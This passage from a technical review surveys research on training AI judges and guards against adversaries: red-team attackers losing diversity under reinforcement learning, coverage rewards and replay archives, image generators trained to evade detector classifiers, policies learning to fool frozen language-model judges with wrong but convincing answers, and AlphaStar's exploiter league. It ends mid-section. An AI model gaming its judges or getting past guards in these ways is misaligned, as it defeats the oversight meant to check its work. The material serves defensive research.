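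Ojha and colleagues instead proposed limiting what the detector can learn. They took CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and left its weights unchanged. To classify an image, they used CLIP's features to find the most similar images in a bank of known real and fake ones. With fakes from only one GAN in the bank, this method was 82% to 84% accurate on images from unseen diffusion and similar models, compared with 53% to 58% for the standard classifiers. Retraining all of CLIP's weights on the same images removed the advantage.

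Park and Owens found the reverse with their much more varied data, where keeping the pretrained weights fixed consistently made detectors worse. The two findings are compatible because features trained on fakes from one source mostly learn that source's marks, whereas features trained on thousands of sources can learn something more general. The frozen features also stopped being reliable as generators changed. A detector from Ojha and colleagues that used them was only 54% accurate on Park and Owens's newer test set.

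None of these generators was trained to fool the detector. They differ because thousands of people built them for different purposes, and nothing pushed them towards exploiting the same weakness in the detector. Training several deceivers against one judge does push them towards the same weakness, because it rewards all of them for finding whatever that judge misses.

### Reinforcement learning narrows an attacker

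Several studies from 2026 measure how this incentive affects attackers trained by reinforcement learning. The defenders in these studies are policies that answer requests or carry out tasks, not judges, and the attacker tries to make them do something they should refuse. A separate classifier or program decides whether the attack succeeded. The attackers are in a similar position to deceivers, so the findings about their variety probably apply to deceivers too, but the findings about defenders are a looser analogy for judges.

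In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a smaller defender, and rewarded the attacker only for success. Each round included two updates to the attacker and one to the defender. Before each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 tasks. Tava ran the 12-round experiment three times with different random seeds.

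To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other tasks. A text-embedding model turned every attack into a vector, placing similar texts close together. Attack diversity retention is then

$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)},$$

where $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between the attacks for task $b$ after $u$ updates. A value of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means that a quarter of the spread has gone.

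Variety ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs, after first rising to 1.41 and 1.66 in two of them. Meanwhile, the first attack's success rate against the untrained defender rose from at most 4% of tasks before training to between 58% and 85% by the end. A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen steady progress and missed the fall in variety.

Part of the decline comes from attacks getting longer, because longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing attacks of similar length gave final values of 0.68 to 0.72. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing the figures drop, so the evidence may look somewhat stronger than it is. Still, the share of near-duplicates rose in every run, from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%.

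Tava also sorted successful attacks into seven broad families. The effective number of families did not always fall when the distances did. In the first run, one family came to dominate, and the effective number fell to about 2 over the last four updates. In the third run, it stayed between about 3.5 and 4.4, yet the attacks lost just as much of their spread as in the first. Much of that narrowing must have happened within families, so a developer who checked only the mix of families would have missed it.

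The same figures give a rough test of whether a population of attackers adds variety. All three attackers started as the same model and differed only in their random seeds and the resulting tasks and training. Pooling their successes from the last three updates gives an effective number of 3.0, which is lower than for the third attacker alone, because the other two mostly added successes from a family it already used. Training three copies of one model clearly does not triple the variety, although seven families are a coarse grouping and the attackers may have differed more within each one.

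### Where the narrowing starts

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) then looked for the cause by comparing three versions of the training. One repeated the original procedure, one kept the defender fixed, and one halved the attacker's learning rate. The table gives the diversity retained and the share of test attacks that succeeded against the untrained defender.

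| Version | Diversity, 12 updates | Success, 12 updates | Diversity, 24 updates | Success, 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained | 0.89 | 50% | 0.55 | 84% |
| Fixed defender | 0.50 | 61% | 0.52 | 67% |
| Half learning rate | 1.00 | 16% | 0.71 | 53% |

With a fixed defender, the attacker had lost half of its variety after 12 updates. Updating the defender delayed the loss by about six updates, but by the end the two attackers were almost equally varied. Halving the learning rate also helped preserve variety, though partly because that attacker had learned less. When Tava compared the three attackers at similar success rates, between 40% and 60%, the one with the halved learning rate was more varied than the first but less varied than the second.

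Each version ran only once, and chance differences were large early on. The co-trained and fixed-defender versions had identical settings until the first defender update, but their diversity differed by 0.16 by then. Each defender update took only about 12 optimiser steps, so heavier defender training might delay the narrowing for longer.

Tava's evidence suggests that the reward is the likely reason attacks become more alike. In the three earlier runs, successful attacks were more similar to each other than attacks in general were at all 72 updates, including the first, so rewarding only success pulls the attacker towards a narrower range of attacks with each update. An attack was also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its closest match in the previous round had succeeded, even when the defender was fixed. In the last four updates of the co-trained version, 83% to 88%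 of attacks began with the same four words.

Sampling probably doesn't explain the narrowing, because the sample of attacks the attacker trained on was about as varied as the full set. A few unusually large updates probably didn't start it either, because the half-rate attacker made only small updates and still narrowed. Tava did not change the reward, so the explanation that the reward causes the narrowing remains a well-supported guess. If it is right, a deceiver rewarded only for fooling the judge will also narrow, and the training data it gives the judge will gradually become less varied.

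### Does an adapting opponent preserve variety?

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2026, first posted in 2025), Liu, Jiang and colleagues found a larger benefit from updating the defender. They had one model play both attacker and defender and trained it in both roles throughout. For comparison, they trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender.

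The attacker trained alone settled on one tactic, out of a list of 35, for 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. Liu and colleagues report an effective number of 1.9 tactics for the attacker trained alone and 4.6 with self-play. A few rare tactics can nearly double this number, since the entropy formula gives 1 for an attacker that uses a single tactic and 1.9 if six other tactics equally share the remaining 13.7% of attacks.

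Tava's results do not necessarily conflict with this. After 12 updates, Tava's co-trained attacker was also far more varied than the one facing a fixed defender, and the difference disappeared later. Liu and colleagues' self-play attacker stayed varied to the end of training, but longer training might have narrowed it too. Their set-up also encouraged more variety. The attacker rewrote prompts from a pool of 26,000, half of them harmless, and was rewarded for keeping each prompt's original intent. Tava's attacker trained on the same 96 tasks repeatedly in each run.

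An adapting defender was not enough to keep attacks varied in the experiments either. In another version of self-play, the model did not reason privately before writing, and its attacks were the least varied of all. Private reasoning may help the attacker find alternatives it would not otherwise consider.

Liu and colleagues also compared the self-play defender with one trained on a fixed set of attacks. They tested 14-billion-parameter versions of both, given the same additional fine-tuning to preserve general conversational ability. Attacks from one benchmark succeeded 37.2% of the time against the self-play defender and 50.5% of the time against the defender trained on fixed attacks. On a second benchmark, the rates were nearly equal, at 10.6% and 10.4%. The self-play defender trained against attacks that were more varied and also adapted to it, so the comparison does not show which difference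 helped. Without the additional fine-tuning, self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on the fixed set.

### Several defenders for one attacker

Training an attacker against several defenders can also keep its strategies varied. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking agent that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of strategies. Training against many defenders, especially ones robust to different attacks, produced more varied strategies.

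They trained an early version against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks found for each one on the other eight. Many attacks did not transfer well, which suggests that the attacker had learned to target each defender's own weaknesses. They give no measure of diversity for the single-defender runs, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They also found that attackers trained against defenders that did not adapt were more prone to collapse and did worse against unfamiliar defenders, in line with Liu and colleagues' result.

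For judge training, this supports having the deceiver face several judges as well as having the judge face several deceivers, as in fictitious play. Whether the benefit carries over may depend on what the deceiver can observe. GPT-Red's attacker could query the defender and revise its attack before submitting it, so it could learn what worked on that particular model. A deceiver that cannot tell which judge it faces gets the most reward from a lie that fools all of them, so its range of lies might narrow even faster.

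OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its model GPT-5.6. In one test, the researchers trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on entire datasets and one entire domain that they had left out of its training. It resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and up to 89% in the best case. This is encouraging evidence of generalisation, but much of it concerns attacks by the same agent, and the researchers did not train an otherwise identical model against a narrower attacker for comparison.

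### Rewarding coverage

If a reward for success narrows the attacker, the developer can add a reward for variety. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, do this with a grid of 120 cells, formed from 12 categories of harm and 10 styles of attack. The attacker states which cell each attack belongs to, and an archive keeps successful attacks from earlier in training. A new attack $x$ earns a bonus for making the archive $\mathcal A$ more evenly spread over the grid. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the bonus is

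$$R_{\text{div}}(x) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{H(\mathcal A \cup \{x\}) - H(\mathcal A)}{\max_b\,[H(\mathcal A \cup \{x_b\}) - H(\mathcal A)]}\right),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the archive's distribution over cells and $x_b$ is an imagined attack in cell $b$.

The numerator is the increase in entropy from adding the new attack, and the denominator is the largest increase that any single attack could bring. One attack hardly changes the entropy of a large archive, so without the denominator the bonus would shrink during training. Dividing by it means that an attack in the emptiest cell always gets a bonus of 1, while an attack in an overfull cell gets 0. Unsuccessful attacks get half the bonus. This encourages exploration, but it also rewards useless attacks in rare cells, a risk that Yao and colleagues warn about.

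Yu and colleagues compared the attacker with one from MAGIC, an earlier co-training method without such a bonus. The table adds the effective number of cells, calculated from the entropies they report.

| Attacks | Cells used, out of 120 | Entropy | Effective number of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, last 15 steps | 55 | 3.382 | 29 |
| DACE, last 15 steps | 106 | 3.457 | 32 |
| DACE, final archive | 120 | 4.298 | 74 |

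DACE's attacker used almost twice as many cells as MAGIC's, but its effective number of cells was only about 8% higher. It evidently concentrated on a few dozen cells and visited many others rarely. Even this comparison is uncertain because the two attackers' attacks were labelled differently. DACE's attacker labels its own attacks and can earn the bonus just by naming a rare cell, although Yu and colleagues audited the labels afterwards. MAGIC's attacker doesn't label its attacks, so Yu and colleagues had to assign them to cells later.

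The archive had an effective number of 74, making it much more varied than the attacker was at the end of training. An attacker that concentrates on different cells at different times can fill an archive evenly without being very varied at any one moment. If that happened here, much of the variety that reaches the defender comes from keeping old attacks.

### Replaying the attacks that still work

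DACE's defender trains on a mixture of new attacks and ones replayed from the archive, chosen by how dangerous they still seem. Each archived attack has a count of successes $s$ and failures $f$ against the defender. Its estimated threat is

$$\hat p = \frac{1+s}{2+s+f}.$$

At the start of each round, the system shrinks both counts by 10%, so old results gradually lose influence as the defender changes. It then draws a random value for each attack from the range of threat levels that are plausible given its counts, and replays the attacks with the highest values. This mostly selects attacks that keep working, but an attack with few trials has a wide range, so it sometimes draws a high value and is replayed too. The system deletes an attack once its estimated threat is below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than 2.

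A new attack enters with one success and no failures, which gives a threat of 0.67. If each replay counts as one trial and the defender resists the attack in the next round, the counts become 0.9 and 1, and the threat falls to 0.49. If the defender resists again a round later, the counts become 0.81 and 1.9, the threat falls to 0.38, and the system deletes the attack.

Removing an attack from the training data soon after the defender learns to resist it is efficient, but it could bring forgetting back. Damani and colleagues' reservoir isn't biased towards removing such attacks. Yu and colleagues found no sign of forgetting, though. When they tested saved defenders against saved attackers, no more than 1.88% of the attacks from an earlier round's attacker succeeded against any defender. Newer attacks in the archive may have resembled the deleted ones closely enough that training on them preserved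 the defender's resistance.

The resulting defenders also resisted unfamiliar attackers better than MAGIC's did. Yu and colleagues tested defenders built on three underlying models, using five automated attack methods and plain harmful requests. Attacks succeeded least often against DACE's defender in all 18 cases. Their average success rate was lower than against MAGIC's defender by 4.3 percentage points for the smaller Qwen model, 6.9 for the larger one and 11.3 for a Llama model. DACE adds both the coverage bonus and the replay, so these comparisons do not show how much each contributed.

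A harder test used attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, whereas the grid covers only single messages. Against the smaller Qwen model, these attacks succeeded on 94.9% of tasks before training, 85.4% after MAGIC and 79.1% after DACE. Variety within the grid helped a little with attacks outside it, but most of those attacks still succeeded.

Variety also made the attacker more useful against other models. Between training steps 150 and 300, the average success rate of DACE's attacker against four unfamiliar defenders rose from 63% to 68%, while that of MAGIC's attacker fell from 44% to 14%. A developer who saved only the latest version of MAGIC's attacker would have kept the least useful one, which did worse than an untrained attacker.

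A similar grid for a judge of mathematics solutions could list types of error along one side and ways of hiding them along the other. A paraphrased lie would stay in the same cell, so it would earn no bonus for filling a new one. Someone would still have to check that each lie contained the error the deceiver named, and a deceiver could invent a trick that didn't fit any cell.

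## Does a judge trained on one generation of adversaries recognise the next?

Training against several deceivers from one round of co-training can teach a judge to recognise others from that round. The next round's deceivers are harder to recognise because they learn to get past the judge. In the most detailed experiment on this, the judges failed almost completely, but they were image classifiers, which are only an analogy for judges of truth. Language-model judges lose only a few points of accuracy on answers from newer models, but nobody had trained those models to fool the judges.

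### Five rounds of image generators

*Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"* (Pathak and Dufour, 2023) trained image generators and classifiers in five rounds, numbered 0 to 4. The generators were GANs, each with its own discriminator. The classifiers, which correspond to judges, were separate networks that learned to tell generated images from real photographs. The main experiment used StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces realistic faces, and every network started from random weights.

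Each round had two stages.

1. Pathak and Dufour trained a pool of generators that differed only in their random starting weights. After round 0, each generator also had to fool one classifier from every earlier round, and these classifiers no longer changed.
2. They trained new classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated images. Each classifier saw images from 15 of that round's generators and none from earlier rounds.

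In round $i$, a generator $G$ minimises

$$-\Big[\log D(G(z)) + \varphi \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} \log C_j(G(z))\Big],$$

where $z$ is random noise, and $D$ and $C_j$ are the probabilities that its discriminator and a classifier from round $j$ give to the image being real. The weight $\varphi$ was only 0.001, but the generators still learned to fool the classifiers early in training.

The number 15 came from a preliminary test of how many generators a classifier needs. A classifier trained on one StyleGAN2 generator did not reliably recognise images from the others, but one trained on several was extremely accurate on 25 generators it had never seen. For small GANs that drew handwritten digits, one generator was enough for good results. One was also enough for StyleGAN2 when Pathak and Dufour restricted it to its most typical faces. The number needed therefore depends on how varied the fakes are.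 Park and Owens's detectors kept improving up to about a thousand generators, but those came from many developers and could differ in more ways.

### Nearly perfect within a round, nearly useless outside it

The table shows the percentage of generated images that each round's classifiers caught. The images came from ten generators that the classifiers had not trained on. All the classifiers also labelled at least 95% of real photographs correctly.

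| Classifiers | Round 0 images | Round 1 images | Round 2 images | Round 3 images | Round 4 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 99.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Round 1 | 0.0 | 99.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Round 2 | 0.1 | 73.4 | 95.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Round 3 | 0.4 | 86.8 | 18.4 | 93.1 | 1.8 |
| Round 4 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 51.0 | 6.8 | 85.8 |

The classifiers caught 86% to nearly 100% of the fakes from their own round but at most 5.3% of those from later rounds, so their accuracy on an even mix of real and later generated images was about 50%. The later generators had trained to fool earlier classifiers, but not the ones in this test, which had learned from a separate set of generators. The later generators' images evidently no longer contained something that all the classifiers of a round relied on.

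The first column shows the opposite failure. Classifiers from rounds 1 to 4 caught fewer than 1% of the images from round 0, which the first classifiers had recognised almost perfectly. The later classifiers hadn't forgotten these images, since each started afresh and had never seen them. The later generators had dropped the features that gave round 0 away, so classifiers trained on the newer data didn't learn to look for them. They then treated images without familiar marks as real, like the detectors with a "sink" class that Ojha and colleagues describe.

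The results between these extremes are irregular. Round 2 classifiers caught 73% of round 1's images, while round 4 classifiers caught only 7% of round 3's. Pathak and Dufour found that these differences recurred across ten trials, but they have no explanation for them.

In Pathak and Dufour's experiments, generators trained to fool more classifiers took no longer to train and produced images of about the same quality. A standard measure of the images' distance from real ones stayed between 36.4 and 37.0 in every round. Kirchner and colleagues' deceivers, in contrast, generally needed more training steps as the rounds went on. One possible reason is that a false solution has to contain an error, whereas a generated face needs no particular flaw.

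The small digit GANs had fewer ways to change. With a low weight on the classifier, the GANs did not fool it. With a higher weight, they fooled the classifier they trained against but not others, and their digits collapsed into simple strokes. How well an adversary can evade a judge therefore depends partly on how many other ways it has to do its task well.

### Why some generators alternate between two sets of tells

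Pathak and Dufour use the term "artifacts" for the regular features that give away a generator's images. In a second version of the experiment, each generator had to fool only the previous round's classifier. They did, but the classifier from two rounds earlier easily detected their images.

Suppose the generators of round 0 leave artifacts A. The training then goes as follows.

1. Round 0's classifiers learn to recognise A.
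2. Round 1's generators avoid A and leave artifacts B, and round 1's classifiers learn B.
3. Round 2's generators have to avoid B, but nothing penalises A any more, so they return to it.
4. Round 2's classifiers learn A again, and round 3's generators go back to B.

This is a two-round cycle. If the generators have to fool classifiers from all earlier rounds, the penalty on A remains, and they have to find a third set of artifacts in round 2. The adversary then responds to every past judge, which is the half of fictitious play that Kim and Lee's set-up leaves out.

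Although the generators in each round trained separately, they developed largely the same new artifacts, which is why classifiers could recognise unseen generators from that round. Fine-tuning a finished round 0 generator to fool a round 0 classifier made it produce the same artifacts as generators trained from scratch in round 1. The 15 generators therefore behaved much like a single kind of adversary. However, within-round accuracy fell from 99% to 86% over the five rounds, and Pathak and Dufour suggest that the generators may eventually stop developing the same artifacts.

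Keeping the old classifiers would help against the alternating generators, since the classifier from two rounds earlier still catches them. It would do little against generators trained to fool every round's classifier. The percentages in the last column add up to less than 11%, so rejecting every image flagged by any classifier from rounds 0 to 3 would catch less than 11% of round 4's images.

### When fooling one judge fools others

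Pathak and Dufour tested whether a second judge would catch what the first one misses, using three classifier architectures. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 have more than 20 million parameters each, and MobileNetV2 has 2.3 million. For each architecture, they trained ten generators, each against a different classifier, and tested the generators on classifiers they had not been trained against. The table gives the average percentage of generated images caught.

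| Classifier tested | Generators that fool ResNet-50 | Generators that fool Inception-v3 | Generators that fool MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5 | 74 | 50 |
| Inception-v3 | 51 | 16 | 53 |
| MobileNetV2 | 31 | 36 | 41 |

A generator that fooled one ResNet-50 classifier also fooled the others, so a second ResNet-50 would have added almost nothing. An Inception-v3 classifier would have caught about half of the images. No generator was trained against two architectures at once, and this protection might disappear if one were.

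MobileNetV2 classifiers shared fewer weaknesses, but their average of 41% covers large differences between them. Among ten of them, six formed a group in which a generator that fooled one fooled nearly all the others. Two more had apparently learned different artifacts, because the first six caught at least 98% of the images from generators trained to fool either of these two. A ninth seemed to have learned the same artifacts as these two, plus others. Generators that fooled it also fooled both of them, but it still caught 60% to 70% of the images from generators trained against them.

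Pathak and Dufour think capacity explains the difference. A large classifier learns most of the artifacts, so a generator has to remove most of them to fool it, and the resulting images also fool other classifiers of the same design. A small classifier learns only some, so a generator can fool it while leaving artifacts that another classifier detects. When a generator was trained against several MobileNetV2 classifiers at once, its images became better at fooling new ones. Training a deceiver against many judges may keep its methods varied, as in OpenAI's work on GPT-Red, but it could also produce lies that work on more judges.

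Language-model judges can share weaknesses across model families. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against small judges that scored the quality of answers. Policies trained against judges that scored without reasoning produced answers that those judges scored highly but a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, did not. Policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring produced manipulative answers that gpt-oss-120b also scored highly, as did GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. The small reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so they may have shared its errors, but that would not explain GPT-4.1's high scores. Adding a second judge from a different model family is therefore not a reliable safeguard, at least for judgements of quality.

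### The classifier nobody trained

Pathak and Dufour found that variety within a round did not protect against the next one. They trained no classifier on several rounds at once, so their results do not show how well training on a mixture of past rounds would have worked.

Training on a mixture of rounds would very likely fix the first column of the cross-play table. Round 0's artifacts were easy to learn, so a classifier that saw both round 0 and round 4 should recognise both. The effect on later rounds is harder to predict. A classifier trained on rounds 0 to 4 might learn five sets of artifacts, and round 5's generators would then move to a sixth, as with style C in the two-style example. Or five sets might be enough to make a more general feature of generated images easier to learn than the separate artifacts. To find out, someone would have to train new generators separately against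 this classifier and one trained on round 4 alone, then test each set of generators on unseen classifiers trained in the same way.

### Newer answers without a deceiver

Judges also go out of date even when nobody is attacking them, because developers keep releasing new models. Singh and colleagues measured this with judges that read two answers to a question and pick the correct one. Both answers come from the same model, so recognising which model wrote an answer does not help. A judge gets credit only if it picks the correct answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

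They divided the answer-writing models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. The weak models date from June to October 2024 and the strong ones from September 2024 to March 2025. Each judge trained on answers from three models in one group. With $\text{Acc}_s(J_w)$ as the accuracy on strong answers of a judge trained on weak ones, and the other combinations written in the same way, the main measures are:

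- **Future-proofing**, $\text{Acc}_s(J_w) - \text{Acc}_w(J_w)$: how a judge's accuracy changes when it moves from the older models' answers to the newer ones'.
- **Refresh advantage**, $\text{Acc}_s(J_s) - \text{Acc}_s(J_w)$: how much better a judge trained on the newer answers does on those answers.
- **Backward compatibility**, $\text{Acc}_w(J_s) - \text{Acc}_w(J_w)$: how well a judge trained on newer answers replaces the old judge on older answers.

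The table gives accuracy in per cent on mathematics questions that the judges had not seen. It covers judges trained by direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one piece of text to another, in this case a correct written verdict to an incorrect one. The judges in the last column trained on weak answers first and then on strong ones.

| Base model of the judge | Answers tested | Untrained | Trained on weak | Trained on strong | Weak, then strong |
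|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weak | 30.8 | 39.4 | 39.6 | 40.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Strong | 27.8 | 33.9 | 40.9 | 37.2 |
| Ministral-8B | Weak | 33.8 | 56.4 | 57.2 | 55.3 |
| Ministral-8B | Strong | 29.1 | 54.9 | 59.2 | 54.8 |
| Mistral-24B | Weak | 40.8 | 68.6 | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| Mistral-24B | Strong | 38.0 | 65.4 | 69.7 | 66.1 |

Future-proofing was negative for all three judges, with losses of about 1.5 to 5.5 points. Across all the training methods Singh and colleagues tried, the loss was 0.9 to 6.2 points in mathematics and below 2 points on multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The untrained judges also did worse on strong answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, so some of the loss is not due to specialisation. This suggests that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* reports the same pattern.

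The refresh advantage avoids this problem because it compares two judges on the same answers. It was 4.3 to 7.0 points in the table, so training on older models' answers left the judges partly specialised to those answers. Backward compatibility was much better, ranging from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 0.7. With 2,500 pairs in each test set, differences of about a point could be due to chance.

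The Mistral judges kept most of the benefit of training when they judged newer models. Training on weak answers raised Ministral-8B's accuracy on strong ones by 25.7 points, about 86% of the 30.0 points gained by training on strong answers directly. The proportion was also about 86% for Mistral-24B, but 47% for Llama. New questions often reduced accuracy more than answers from new models did. The Mistral-24B judge trained on strong answers scored 79.1% on new answers to questions from its training set, but 69.7% on new questions.

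This result is far better than the image classifiers', but it doesn't show that language-model judges are more robust. None of Singh and colleagues' newer models had been trained to get past these judges, so they were not adversarial. The judges also started from pretrained models, while the classifiers started from random weights. Either difference could explain the gap.

### Updating a judge or training a new one

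Singh and colleagues trained old judges further on strong answers, but in all three cases these updated judges were still about 4 points less accurate on strong answers than new judges. The published accuracies therefore do not support their conclusion that further training removes most of the new judges' advantage. The near-zero values behind that conclusion are the updated judges' gains over the old ones, which were 3.3 points for Llama, 0.7 for Mistral-24B and zero for Ministral. The updated judges made one pass through the strong answers and the new judges made three, so longer training might narrow the gap.

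Updating did not clearly preserve accuracy on old answers either. For two base models, the updated judges were about half a point better on weak answers than judges trained only on strong answers, but for the third they were nearly 2 points worse. Singh and colleagues trained no judge on a mix of weak and strong answers, so neither their study nor Pathak and Dufour's tests the historical mixture.

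Detectors of generated images also become less accurate on newer images without an adversary. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested five detectors on 33 generators and scored them by area under the ROC curve, where 100 is perfect. The best detector scored 96.1 overall and 93.4 on the 14 generators released after its validation data. Among the others, the largest drop was 5.9 points. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) examined 10,866 generated images that circulated between 2023 and 2025. The share that existing detectors caught declined steadily, while false alarms stayed about the same. This fits the threshold problem that Park and Owens found, although the two 2026 studies used different images.

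### Answers trained to get past the judge

Recent experiments with frozen judges suggest that newness and adaptation have very different effects. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models to solve school mathematics problems, with a judge's approval as the only reward. The judges were ordinary prompted models that had not been trained against any adversary. Wang set each judge's threshold to accept 80% of correct answers at the start. The table shows the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, which initially answered 33% of test problems correctly.

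| Judge's parameters | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101 to 150 | Model's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |

The model learned to convince the judges without getting better at mathematics. Even the largest judge, which held up best, accepted three times as many wrong answers as before. Judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three model families differed widely in how far the model could fool them, so size was not the only factor. These figures are not directly comparable with Singh and colleagues' accuracies, but they suggest that a loss of a few points on newer models is a poor guide to what an adaptive deceiver could do.

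Training a judge on the current generation's answers helps even when the answerer is not an adversary. In *$V_1$*, one model learned both to write programs and to compare them. It did better on every benchmark when it practised comparing its own current programs than when it practised on programs the base model had written before training. The benchmarks score the programs that are chosen in the end, so they do not measure judging separately.

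Two experiments from late 2026 test guards, which are judges that decide whether to allow a request or an action. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained populations of attackers and guards together. In one version, the attackers rewrote harmful requests to get them past the guards. Co-training cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 36.0% to 4.6%. The share was 8.9% for WildGuard, a guard trained on a fixed dataset rather than against adapting attackers. These figures do not show how the co-trained guard would do against a later generation of attackers.

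In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) played all their saved attackers and guards against each other and used the results to choose which opponents each side trained against, as in PSRO. Training used only 65 pairs of tasks. They then froze the guard, whose learned rules are written in ordinary language, and tested it on 677 new scenarios. The attacker in these tests was built on a different model and could read the guard's messages and adjust its attempts. It succeeded 14.1% of the time on average, compared with 78.4% with no guard and 55.0% with the best alternative. The attacker adapted within each scenario but was not trained further against the frozen guard, and it was further training of this kind that defeated Pathak and Dufour's classifiers.

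## What do dedicated exploiter agents add?

A saved deceiver can only reuse tricks it has already learned, and several deceivers that train together may all learn the same trick. An exploiter searches for tricks that one particular opponent still misses. Further training of this kind defeated Pathak and Dufour's classifiers. A developer can also use it while developing the judge, to find weaknesses before anyone else does.

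*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known system with exploiters, DeepMind's AlphaStar. It plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player sees only part of what the other is doing, and it ranked above 99.8% of human players. Playing StarCraft is only an analogy for judging truth, but Vinyals and colleagues measured what each type of exploiter contributed.

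### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft, strategy A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, so an agent that plays only against its latest self may cycle through strategies. Vinyals and colleagues therefore drew training opponents from a league, a growing pool of current agents, saved copies of earlier ones and exploiters. Every agent started as a copy of a network trained to imitate human games, and was then trained to win by reinforcement learning. Twelve agents trained at once: three main agents (one for each playable race), three main exploiters and six league exploiters.

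| Agent | Opponents | When it saves a copy | When it resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% all saved players, 15% saved main exploiters and players it can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time it saves a copy |
| League exploiter | All saved players | After beating every saved player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | With 25% probability each time it saves a copy |

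Only the main agents are meant for use after training. A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the current main agents, while a league exploiter looks for a strategy that no player in the pool can beat. Neither has to play well in general, and main exploiters never target league exploiters. A newly reset main exploiter loses nearly every game, which gives it little to learn from. So when it is winning fewer than 20% of its games, it plays about half of them against earlier copies of the main agents, mostly ones near its own level.

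Resets keep the exploiters varied. By the time an exploiter saves a copy, it has specialised in one strategy, which the main agents will soon learn to beat. If it carried on from there, it would probably find only variations on that strategy. After a reset, it starts again from the network that imitates people and may discover a different weakness. Tava's attackers lost variety as they trained, which suggests that language models need something similar. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) trains an attacker to write harmful prompts and restarts it each time the defending model has trained on its attacks. It then trains the final defender on the attacks from all rounds together.

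### Choosing opponents by win rate

AlphaStar's league eventually contained almost 900 players. Fictitious play would give them all equal weight, which wastes most games on opponents that the agent already beats. Vinyals and colleagues instead used prioritised fictitious self-play, in which agent $A$ meets saved opponent $B$ with probability

$$P(B) = \frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}.$$

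The sum runs over all candidate opponents $C$, and the function $f$ turns a win rate into a weight. The default, $f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p$, gives the most weight to the opponents that beat the agent most often, and a larger $p$ shifts more weight to them. The alternative, $f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x)$, gives the most weight to opponents at about the agent's own level. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use it because an agent learns little from an opponent that always wins.

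Suppose an agent beats one opponent in 90% of games, a second in 50% and a third in 10%. The table gives the probability of facing each opponent.

| Weighting | Beats it 90% of the time | Beats it 50% of the time | Beats it 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| $f_{\text{hard}}$, $p=1$ | 7% | 33% | 60% |
| $f_{\text{hard}}$, $p=2$ | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| $f_{\text{var}}$ | 21% | 58% | 21% |

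The weighting matters more in a large league, where a successful exploiter is one player among hundreds. If an agent beats 899 players in 95% of games and one exploiter in 10%, equal weights give the exploiter 0.1% of the games. The hard weighting gives it 2% with $p=1$ and 26% with $p=2$. An agent trained with equal weights could keep losing to the exploiter and still have a high average win rate.

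Both functions give no weight to an opponent that the agent always beats, so the agent could forget how to beat it. DACE deletes attacks that have stopped working, which carries the same risk. AlphaStar keeps its saved players and continually updates the win rates, so an opponent returns to training once the agent starts losing to it again. A judge's developer could do the same by regularly testing the judge on a stored sample of each deceiver's lies and using the share it catches as its win rate.

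### What each type of agent contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the design in a smaller version of the experiment, with one map, one race and 10 billion training steps. They first varied how main agents chose opponents, without any exploiters. They measured strength by Elo rating against a fixed set of test agents; the game's built-in "elite" bot scores 603 and an agent that only imitates people scores 936. They measured forgetting by an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

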